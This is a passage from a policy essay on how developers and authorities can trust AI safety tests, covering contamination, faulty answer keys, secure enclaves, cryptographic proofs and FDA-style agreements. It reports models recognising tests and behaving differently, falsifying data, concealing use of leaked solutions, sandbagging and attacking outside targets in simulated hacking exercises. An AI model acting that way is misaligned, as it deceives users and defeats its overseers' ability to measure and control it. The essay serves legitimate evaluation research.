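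Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, and a later result is evidence against it. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in a harder set, and Epoch withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, including five of the withheld problems. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, whereas training on the answers would produce the opposite pattern. Eight successes are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. But the comparison was possible only because Epoch had withheld some problems, while in December 2024 readers had to take OpenAI's word that it had kept the agreement.

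Leaked answers can also raise a score even if the model never trained on them. In one honesty test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were in the files. In 70.1% of cases, the model used a leaked solution without telling the user.

Epoch has since found a way to avoid secret answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a July 2026 test of published problems that nobody has solved, which Epoch alone owns. A program checks any proposed solution, and Epoch retires a problem once someone solves it. Anyone can buy the checking programs, though at launch only OpenAI had. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a similar test of 68 open problems, written for the proof-checking software Lean. By late October, 17 had been solved, and Epoch could show that every solution came after the training data of every model it had evaluated.

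Publishing unsolved problems and having a program check the answers works much better for mathematics than for safety. Finding new flaws in current software is a fairly close safety equivalent, but nobody should publish an unsolved problem in making a pathogen, and no program could safely check the answer.

The incentives differ too. OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but training a model on the questions in a dangerous-capability test would make it look more dangerous. So an authority has more reason to fear that a developer will train its model to do badly on those questions, or to refuse the jailbreaks in a safeguard test while similar ones still work. Developers know about this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that other AI models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests, and that half the prompts came from an attacker model OpenAI had not used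 to create training data.

### How often the questions are wrong

FrontierMath also shows why a developer might distrust a secret test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and people had been citing scores on the test for a year and a half. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors.

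Other tests have similar problems. The Agentic Analyst's *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading* reviews all 220 questions and answer keys in a finance test and reports faults in 163 of the keys, or 74%. In 75 cases the fault was bad enough to fail a correct answer. These counts are one person's judgement, and the percentages don't carry over to safety evaluations because neither finance nor mathematics tests measure danger. The errors do show that an expert-written test can be badly wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

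At least one important safety test has a related fault. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, calls the hacking test ExploitGym "horribly broken" because some of its 869 tasks are impossible. Nobody knows how many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 42.4%. It therefore failed more than half the tasks, but if only half are possible, it solved about 85% of the possible ones. An official who knew only the score could badly underestimate the model. According to METR, the impossible tasks also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

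Errors in a test can help the developer as well as hurt it. Suppose an authority treats a model as too dangerous if it answers at least 80% of 200 questions correctly, and the model knows the answers to 170, or 85%. If 20 of the answer keys are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the model gets credit for only 153, or 76.5%, and passes. Wrong keys in a capability test therefore tend to cause false passes, while a grader who counts harmless textbook knowledge as dangerous tends to cause false failures. Each side has a reason to look harder for the errors that work against it.

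A test can also be biased even when every question is sound. OpenAI discloses that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' low refusal rates were expected. Someone who saw only the scores would overestimate how much Astra had improved. If an authority kept the origin of its questions secret, a developer could not rule out that officials had built them around its model's known weaknesses.

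### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test even if it has never seen the questions. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave well only until the test ends. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests similarly, using software that recognised laboratory conditions and cut pollution only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to do this in training without the developer intending it.

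In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Two of the researchers work at AISI. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

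Models that can distinguish tests from real use often don't mention it in their responses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models and found that the activations of all six distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model had recognized a test. The strength of the internal signal was also a very poor predictor of which responses would mention a test.

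Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception over three days before the model's September release. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% when the model was set to think for as long as possible. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI itself writes that tests in which a model reasons about its graders "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals" (tests the model saw in training).

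OpenAI also tried to make a test that was harder to recognise. It took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol redo the last step of each, and used another model to simulate the tools. Astra still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of real improvement than Apollo's test could provide, although it can't rule out test awareness that left no visible signs.

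Critics have also attacked OpenAI's "honeypot" test, in which a hacking task contains a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Astra never took the shortcut, while Sol usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the setup was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it, because it reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI partly answers this in its system card, which says that Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was impossible, not whether the shortcut was a trap. Even so, a model that suspects any kind of trick may behave more carefully than it otherwise would.

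Suspecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the environment was simulated, the result overstates the danger. But AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real targets.

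The effect of test awareness on behaviour probably varies by model and by test, so testers need to measure it each time. The effect was large in the o3 experiment described in the previous section. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) adds that Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in two Claude models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, and found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to believe a scenario was fake and took the unauthorised action anyway.

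Tests of what a model can do are less distorted when the model recognises them, because a success demonstrates the ability either way. Anthropic had an AI grader check 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none that would have affected the results.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model has passed a test of how it tends to behave, because the model recognised the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so clearly recognised them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for the same reason. A licensing authority would need a rule for such cases. Counting "no verdict" as a pass would let the models best at spotting tests through most easily,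 while counting it as a fail might mean blocking most leading models.

Models can recognise tests written by any party, but developers have an advantage because they can build realistic tests from their own customers' and employees' requests. A government or an outside evaluator usually has to invent a scenario, and invented scenarios are easier to spot. A secret test written by officials could therefore be the best protected against leaks but among the easiest for a model to recognise. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which an authority could do without revealing any questions.

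### Making a secret test easier to trust

An authority can start by publishing everything except the full set of questions. This includes the danger it is testing for, how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, the tools and token budget, the scoring rules, the threshold and a few examples. Epoch publishes much of this for FrontierMath, including the exact prompt and a limit of a million tokens per problem. A developer can then object that a topic is irrelevant or a budget is too small. But it still can't find errors in the answer key for the hidden questions, and the authority may have picked its best questions as examples.

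A neutral custodian could hold the questions, run the test and release only the results. The authority then couldn't swap questions halfway through, and the developer couldn't see them in advance. But the model has to read the questions, and if it runs on the developer's servers, they will pass through the developer's systems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records its author's belief that the common impression at the time was that companies were quite unlikely to extract questions from their logs. That may have been right for a mathematics ranking, but a company has more reason to do so when a model's release depends on the result. The custodian could run the model on its own machines, which would require the developer to trust it with the weights, or it could retire every question after one run.

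FrontierMath also shows that a test's custodian needs to negotiate good terms with its sponsor. Epoch kept some of the answers from its sponsor, but it had agreed to let the sponsor decide when the public could learn of the sponsorship. Some of the answers were also wrong, and having a custodian did not correct them.

A cryptographic commitment lets anyone check that a test's designer did not change it after seeing the results. The designer puts the questions, answers, scoring rules and threshold into one file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function. This produces a short string of characters, called a hash, which the designer publishes before the test. Changing one character of the file would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. After the test, the designer reveals the file and the random number so that anyone can recompute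 the hash and check that it matches. The random number keeps people from guessing simple contents. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100%, someone could hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

A commitment shows that the test hasn't changed, but not that it is any good. An author could commit to ten tests and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted, much as a developer can publish the best of three runs. A public register of all commitments would prevent this, provided that results lapse if the author doesn't reveal the file by an agreed date.

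The author has to retire questions once it has revealed them, and replacing questions regularly is sensible anyway. OpenAI built a new version of its ExploitBench test from software flaws found between June and August 2026, because it was concerned that Astra's exposure to older flaws might have affected the results. Outsiders can check retired questions for errors, and the authority can correct old scores. But new questions have had less checking than old ones, and scores on different questions are hard to compare. CAISI's method of estimating ability and difficulty together can help compare them if some models take both versions.

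The main drawback of checking retired questions is that it comes too late for a developer that has already lost three months to a faulty test. Developers need some way to look at the questions before the result counts.

The authority could let the developer inspect a random sample. Suppose a test has 200 questions. The authority publishes a separate fingerprint for each one, and the developer settles on the exact version of the model it will submit. The two sides then draw 30 questions by a lottery that neither controls. The authority reveals those 30, the developer checks them against the fingerprints, and the test goes ahead with the other 170. The developer can't train the submitted model on the 30 questions because that version is already fixed. Proving that the developer later releases the same version is a separate problem.

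If 20 of the 200 questions are faulty, the chance that the sample misses all of them is the number of ways to choose 30 questions from the 180 sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 30 from all 200:

C(180, 30) / C(200, 30) ≈ 0.032

So the developer would find at least one faulty question about 97% of the time. If 42% of the test's questions were faulty, as in the original FrontierMath, a sample of 30 would contain about 13 faulty ones.

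A clean sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only five of the 200 questions were faulty, the sample would miss them all 44% of the time. If 17 were faulty, it would still miss them all more than 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every fault, which FrontierMath's reviewers evidently didn't. If 20 questions were faulty but the inspector could recognise only 10 of them, the chance of finding nothing would rise from 3% to 19%.

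The developer also has little reason to report a wrong answer key that makes its model look weaker, so someone without a stake in the result, perhaps the custodian, should inspect the same 30 questions and report errors that make the model look either weaker or stronger. Even then, inspecting a sample cannot show what the authority left out of the test.

### Can classified criteria meet these conditions?

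The US benchmark for deciding which models need review is classified, so developers can't inspect it in the ordinary way. Some ways of checking a secret test would still work. Officials could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, which would reveal nothing about its contents. They could later show the file to a judge or an inspector with a security clearance, who could check that it matches the fingerprint. They could also retire old questions, although they could not publish them.

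Custody and sampling are harder when everyone who sees the questions needs a clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in private industry can get one, but the most sensitive material is off limits to the private sector. A company could send a cleared employee to inspect 30 questions. If she found a mistake, she might not be able to explain it to the colleagues deciding whether to contest the result. A cleared custodian could rule on her objection, but the company would have to accept the ruling without knowing the reasons.

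The best way to reduce this problem is to classify less. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how much of the testing needs secret information. They argue that even in biology, evaluators can test much of what matters with questions that aren't sensitive, such as ones about troubleshooting laboratory methods. An authority could put those questions in an ordinary held-out test, keep a small classified test for the rest, and score the two separately so that a developer knows which one it failed.

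The threshold is usually the easiest part to disclose. Publishing that a model needs review if it solves 60% of a set of secret tasks reveals almost nothing about the tasks to an attacker, but it lets developers know the standard they have to meet and stops officials from changing it later.

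## How to check a result without trusting the party that reports it

A published fingerprint can show that nobody changed a secret test, but it doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. Someone who trusts a report that a model scored 40%, safely below a threshold of 60%, accepts four claims: that the testers ran the stated test, ran it on the stated model, put in the stated effort, and tested the same model the public later gets.

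Whoever runs a test can misreport it, as some of the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. A tester can also run the whole test but leave out the attempts that went badly. Asking for complete transcripts makes this harder, although a language model can now write convincing fakes.

The developer mostly controls which model gets tested. Closed models run on its servers, so it could send an evaluator's requests to a weaker or better-behaved version. An evaluator who sees only the answers probably wouldn't notice unless the results conflicted with the developer's other published scores or an employee reported the switch. The developer could also provide the wrong version by mistake, because it may have many checkpoints of the same model.

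Either side can misstate how much effort went into a test. A developer might describe a half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's abilities as thorough, and an authority might report that a jailbreak took ten attempts when it took 500. Computing bills show how many tokens the testers used, but not how good their prompts were. Another team usually exposes weak elicitation by getting a much higher score.

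After the test, only the developer can change the model it releases. It may have good reasons to do so, such as fixing a bug or compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, but either change can alter the model's behaviour. Outsiders can detect this by repeating part of the test on the public version.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

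LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), these contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The votes were real, but the claim about which model they were for did not hold up. Meta had not fully hidden the difference, since its announcement included the word "experimental". The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta freely in the interview, but his account on this point fits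 what LMArena found.

People caught the substitution quickly because they could download the released model and compare it with the submitted one. Outsiders could not do this with a closed model and a classified test. In a safety evaluation, a developer might be tempted to submit a more cautious version than customers will get.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena still has to take the company's word for this, so the better safeguard is that it marks an early score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes on the public version. A licensing authority could similarly repeat a random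 part of its test after launch.

New votes also help against selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before Llama 4's release, and found that a few companies could test many variants and choose the best score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high, on average. A second round of voting removes that inflation, but not the advantage of a model that Meta had tuned to please voters. Arena still lets companies test several variants privately.

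### Reviewing the records

The easiest way to check a developer's safety claims is to read its records and ask questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much this can accomplish. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

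METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every cut and given accurate reasons. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's staff read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers.

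In one of its answers, Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions and learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably a mistake, since Anthropic itself found the evidence against it.

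By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee to check the answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models. Those estimates helped METR judge whether Opus 4 was likely to be dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR agreed that the risk was low, but its review was far from the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, at which an auditor can rule out deception.

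METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found a problem by comparing two of Anthropic's own documents. The risk report stated that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, however, three had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR could not tell how much the follow-up had pressured them.

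Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because of evidence that no internal record could have provided: people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

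The company can also influence which reviews the public sees. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive information. Redactions can also be hard to spot. In its four-company pilot, METR pointed them out only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Sometimes nobody asks for a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

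### Repeating the test or watching it

A second team can repeat a test without trusting the first team's records. But small differences between the two scores are hard to interpret because models don't give the same answers every time, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. If two honest teams each run the test once, their scores will differ by at least 10 percentage points more than a third of the time. If each team runs every task 20 times, a gap that large becomes very unlikely and would be good evidence that something was wrong, but the test would cost 20 times as much.

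Replication by a second team does not prove which model either team tested. If both teams send their requests to the developer's servers, both could receive answers from the same substitute model. Outsiders also benefit only if the second team publishes its findings, and CAISI did not publish its findings after retesting Fable 5's safeguards.

A witness in the room can catch things that a second team would miss. She can see whether the tester discards a bad attempt, choose at random which tasks to run, and ask for a fingerprint of the model's weights file. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR's visits to OpenAI this year suggest that small teams can now do at least some of this work.

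But the witness still has to trust the developer's computer. An engineer could alter the software in advance to show her the right fingerprint while a different model answered the questions, and she would see nothing unusual.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a secure enclave, which even the computer's owner can't read or alter if the hardware works as intended. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses one to run tests for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other.

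The enclave starts up with software that both sides can inspect, and creates a public key and a matching secret key. The hardware then signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer uses the public key to encrypt and send its model, and the evaluator does the same with its test. Only the enclave can decrypt them. It runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a second statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. That statement goes into a public log.

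When the evaluation runs in a secure enclave, the developer never sees the questions, the evaluator never sees the model's weights, and neither can change the score. The same method can show that the released model is the one that was tested. The developer runs the public version in an enclave too, and the enclave stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the test log. Users can then get a signed statement with each answer confirming that it came from the tested model.

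The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compressed to fit, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the extra cost of the enclave itself. They expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but did not test this.

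At the prototype's speed, a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take about 15 months, even with the much smaller Llama model. The secure GPUs that Schnabl and colleagues considered also could not work together on one model, which would rule out models too large for a single GPU. Their three benchmarks used prompts and short answers, but a cyber test also needs a simulated network, which someone would have to secure too.

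Compression also made the model less accurate. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop like that could let the compressed model pass when the full one would fail. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

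Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Its conflicting interests in the Fable 5 dispute would give both developers and officials reason to object. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would give a thief more chances, since one broken enclave could leak the model or the questions.

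### Cryptographic proofs

A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to AI tests in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software turns a model's calculations into a long list of equations. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on a question, and produces a proof that weights with that fingerprint give that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the maker of the developer's hardware.

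Producing the proofs was slow. The language model in the experiments had only 250,000 parameters, yet one proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Checking it took less than three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of computing, though several machines could share the work. Proving time rose roughly in proportion to the number of calculations. If it also rose in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a crude assumption, proving one token from a model with 8 billion parameters would take nearly three years.

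These figures are from early 2024. South and colleagues noted then that other researchers were speeding up such proofs, so the figures are a poor guide to what the proofs require today. But they show why nobody could have used this system on a leading model at the time.

A developer can save most of the work of proving which model produced its answers by doing so only for the answers that someone challenges. It gives every answer immediately and keeps the records it would need to prove it later. If it secretly used a different model for 5% of requests, 60 randomly chosen challenges would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), provided it couldn't predict which answers people would challenge. This would be a good way to check that the released model is still the tested one, because every substitution would risk exposure.

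Like cryptographic commitments, enclaves and proofs don't reveal tests that the developer ran but didn't publish, unless every run must appear in a public register. Both methods can show that a program allowed ten attempts and 2.5 million tokens, but they can't rule out that a more skilled team would have elicited more capability from the model with the same budget.

### What 300 clean trials prove

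Suppose that all four claims are true, and that a model's safeguards withstood 300 harmful requests chosen at random. If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a system passes all 300 trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. When a large number of trials produces no failures, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, so it matters whether the tester dismissed one bad run as a glitch. Even a rate just under 1% could mean almost 10,000 failures in a million such requests.

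The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the ones in the test, but attackers try one approach after another and keep what works. If one request in a million gets past the safeguards, 300 random requests have about a 0.03% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, held against publicly known jailbreaks but not against the new one that AISI's testers invented. Random trials can estimate how often safeguards fail in ordinary misuse, but an authority worried about skilled attackers needs results from tests in which skilled people tried to break them.

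A verified result also can't be better than the test. South and colleagues accept that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would have signed scores on the original, faulty version of FrontierMath as well as on the corrected one.

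## Terms on which both sides can accept a test

It is better for a developer and an authority to argue over a test's rules before the test is run, when neither knows which rules will help it. If a developer objects to a test after failing it, or an authority tightens a test after a model passes, either may be right about the test, but its argument will look motivated by the result. American drug companies have been able to argue over trial rules with their regulator in advance since 1997.

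### The Special Protocol Assessment

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a new drug, based largely on trials that the company designs. According to *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* (Valentine and Varond, 2016), companies complained that a change of staff or opinion at the FDA could bring new requirements long after a trial had started. Congress responded by letting companies agree on a trial's design with the FDA in advance, through the Special Protocol Assessment.

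The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the procedure. The company normally meets officials first. It then submits the full plan, with specific questions, before the trial starts, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If officials need outside advice, they are supposed to tell the company within those 45 days why they need it and when to expect a reply. A company that sends in unrequested changes during the review usually has to start again. The FDA's written answer states what it accepts and what it doesn't, such as who can take part, the dose, what the trial will measure and how the company will analyse the results.

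If the two sides can't agree, the company can revise the plan, ask for another meeting or run the trial anyway, and the FDA will still consider the results. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA reviews the whole application. A company that departs from the plan loses the agreement's protection.

Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the terms only with the company's written consent, or if the responsible director finds a new "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug". Examples include data that undermine the agreed measure, safety problems in related drugs, and false or missing information from the company. The director must give written reasons and offer a meeting before withdrawing an agreement, then offer another meeting afterwards. The company can then appeal to more senior officials. The FDA reports that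 it withdrew fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016.

### How Amarin lost its agreement

The best-known withdrawal concerned Vascepa, Amarin's drug for lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2009 the FDA agreed to a trial called ANCHOR, which would measure triglycerides in patients already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs. Doctors wanted to know whether the drug prevented heart attacks and strokes, and the trial used lower triglycerides as a stand-in.

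ANCHOR succeeded, but in three large trials, other drugs had meanwhile lowered triglycerides in patients on statins without preventing more heart disease. In October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use until Amarin finished a larger trial that counted heart attacks and similar events. The FDA then withdrew the agreement. Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). The company asked the FDA to reconsider and then appealed to two higher levels, but lost each time.

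Amarin's anger was understandable, because it had done everything it had agreed to do, but the FDA had good grounds too. The *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a sworn statement by an FDA official in a lawsuit Amarin had brought, explains that the agency also removed similar approved uses from the labels of two competing drugs. That suggests the FDA had changed its mind about the science rather than about Amarin. The agency also told Amarin what evidence would satisfy it. The larger trial, with 8,179 patients, eventually provided that evidence, and The Hospitalist (2019) reports that the FDA approved Vascepa in December 2019 for reducing cardiovascular events. The drug's later success doesn't make the withdrawal a mistake, because ANCHOR had never measured heart attacks.

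Valentine and Varond object more generally that the FDA's examples of a substantial scientific issue are so broad that the agency appears to claim "nearly unlimited discretion" to withdraw. The FDA kept those examples in its final guidance and added another.

An AI test also stands in for a real-world danger, but it can stop being a good stand-in much faster. A set of hacking tasks that both sides accept in January may be a poor guide to real attacks by June. An AI agreement with a fixed expiry date, perhaps after six months, would reflect this more accurately than a long one that the authority has to keep withdrawing. The two sides would also have to agree on the main terms before the developer finishes training, because forty-five days is longer than most outside evaluators have had with a new model.

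### What AI agreements already say

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after release, and plans to suggest safety improvements with the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the agreements were not legally binding. In May 2026, when CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

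Neither announcement mentions a threshold, a minimum testing period, a right to publish or a way to settle disputes. NIST presents the agreements' flexibility as an advantage, which it probably is while both sides cooperate. But as far as the public can tell, the agreements contained nothing Anthropic could cite in June.

Little about AISI's agreements appears to be public. In a 2024 statement quoted by MeriTalk, Anthropic said that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two institutes. A developer that accepts one government's test should therefore ask who else will see the results.

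When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made further commitments to the US government. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give selected agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and its own staff will work alongside the testers. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. These commitments cover access and information, but not what happens if an agency objects to what it finds.

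OpenAI has published more detailed terms for private evaluators, including contract excerpts. It reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the excerpts, evaluators may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the contract terms and the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An alarming result from an early checkpoint can therefore stay confidential after the finished model is on sale. One excerpt lifts the restrictions on most information after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic work based on the public version. An evaluator under those terms could repeat its test after launch and publish the results, but the more important test is often the one run without safeguards.

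An accuracy review by the developer is useful because evaluators make mistakes about systems they have studied for only two weeks, but it doesn't require giving the developer a veto. The right to remove specific kinds of secrets and attach a reply would protect the developer almost as well.

### What to settle before a run

The two sides should first agree on the test's scope. The authority should name the danger and explain how the model could lead to it, and the developer can then refuse any task unrelated to that danger. The authority can reject results from any version other than the one the developer plans to release, except for a copy without safeguards used to test what the model can do.

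The threshold rests on a value judgement about harm and delay, so neither the developer nor a private evaluator should have the final word on it. The developer can comment on the threshold and can fairly refuse to be bound by one that officials set after seeing its score.

The parties should write down the tools, number of attempts and token budget for elicitation, and match them to the resources a serious attacker could have. An authority can refuse a budget that runs out while scores are still rising, and a developer can refuse an open-ended search for jailbreaks in which a single jailbreak fails the model however much effort it took, since probably no model would pass.

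Reviewers should comment on a test's design while the designers can still refine it, which is when the Frontier Model Forum says reviews are most valuable. The designers should answer each objection in writing, as OpenAI did with outside advice on gpt-oss. The developer could also get five working days to propose factual corrections to the final report, and the evaluator could publish any correction it rejects, with its reasons.

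Deadlines are harder to agree on, because someone loses out when the authority misses one. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer gains by handing over documents slowly, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing. The parties could pause the deadline whenever the testers are waiting for something from the developer, and let the authority extend it once, with written reasons. Once the deadline had passed, a minor update could go ahead automatically. For a model that earlier tests had put near the threshold, the authority would have to issue a formal restriction, which the developer could appeal.

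A developer whose model fails should get a retest once it has changed something relevant. The retest should use new tasks, and the first result should stay on record. Repeating the test on an unchanged model would only give a dangerous model more chances to pass by luck. After a pass, the authority should be able to reopen the decision only if it has new evidence, such as a serious jailbreak, and shares it with the developer.

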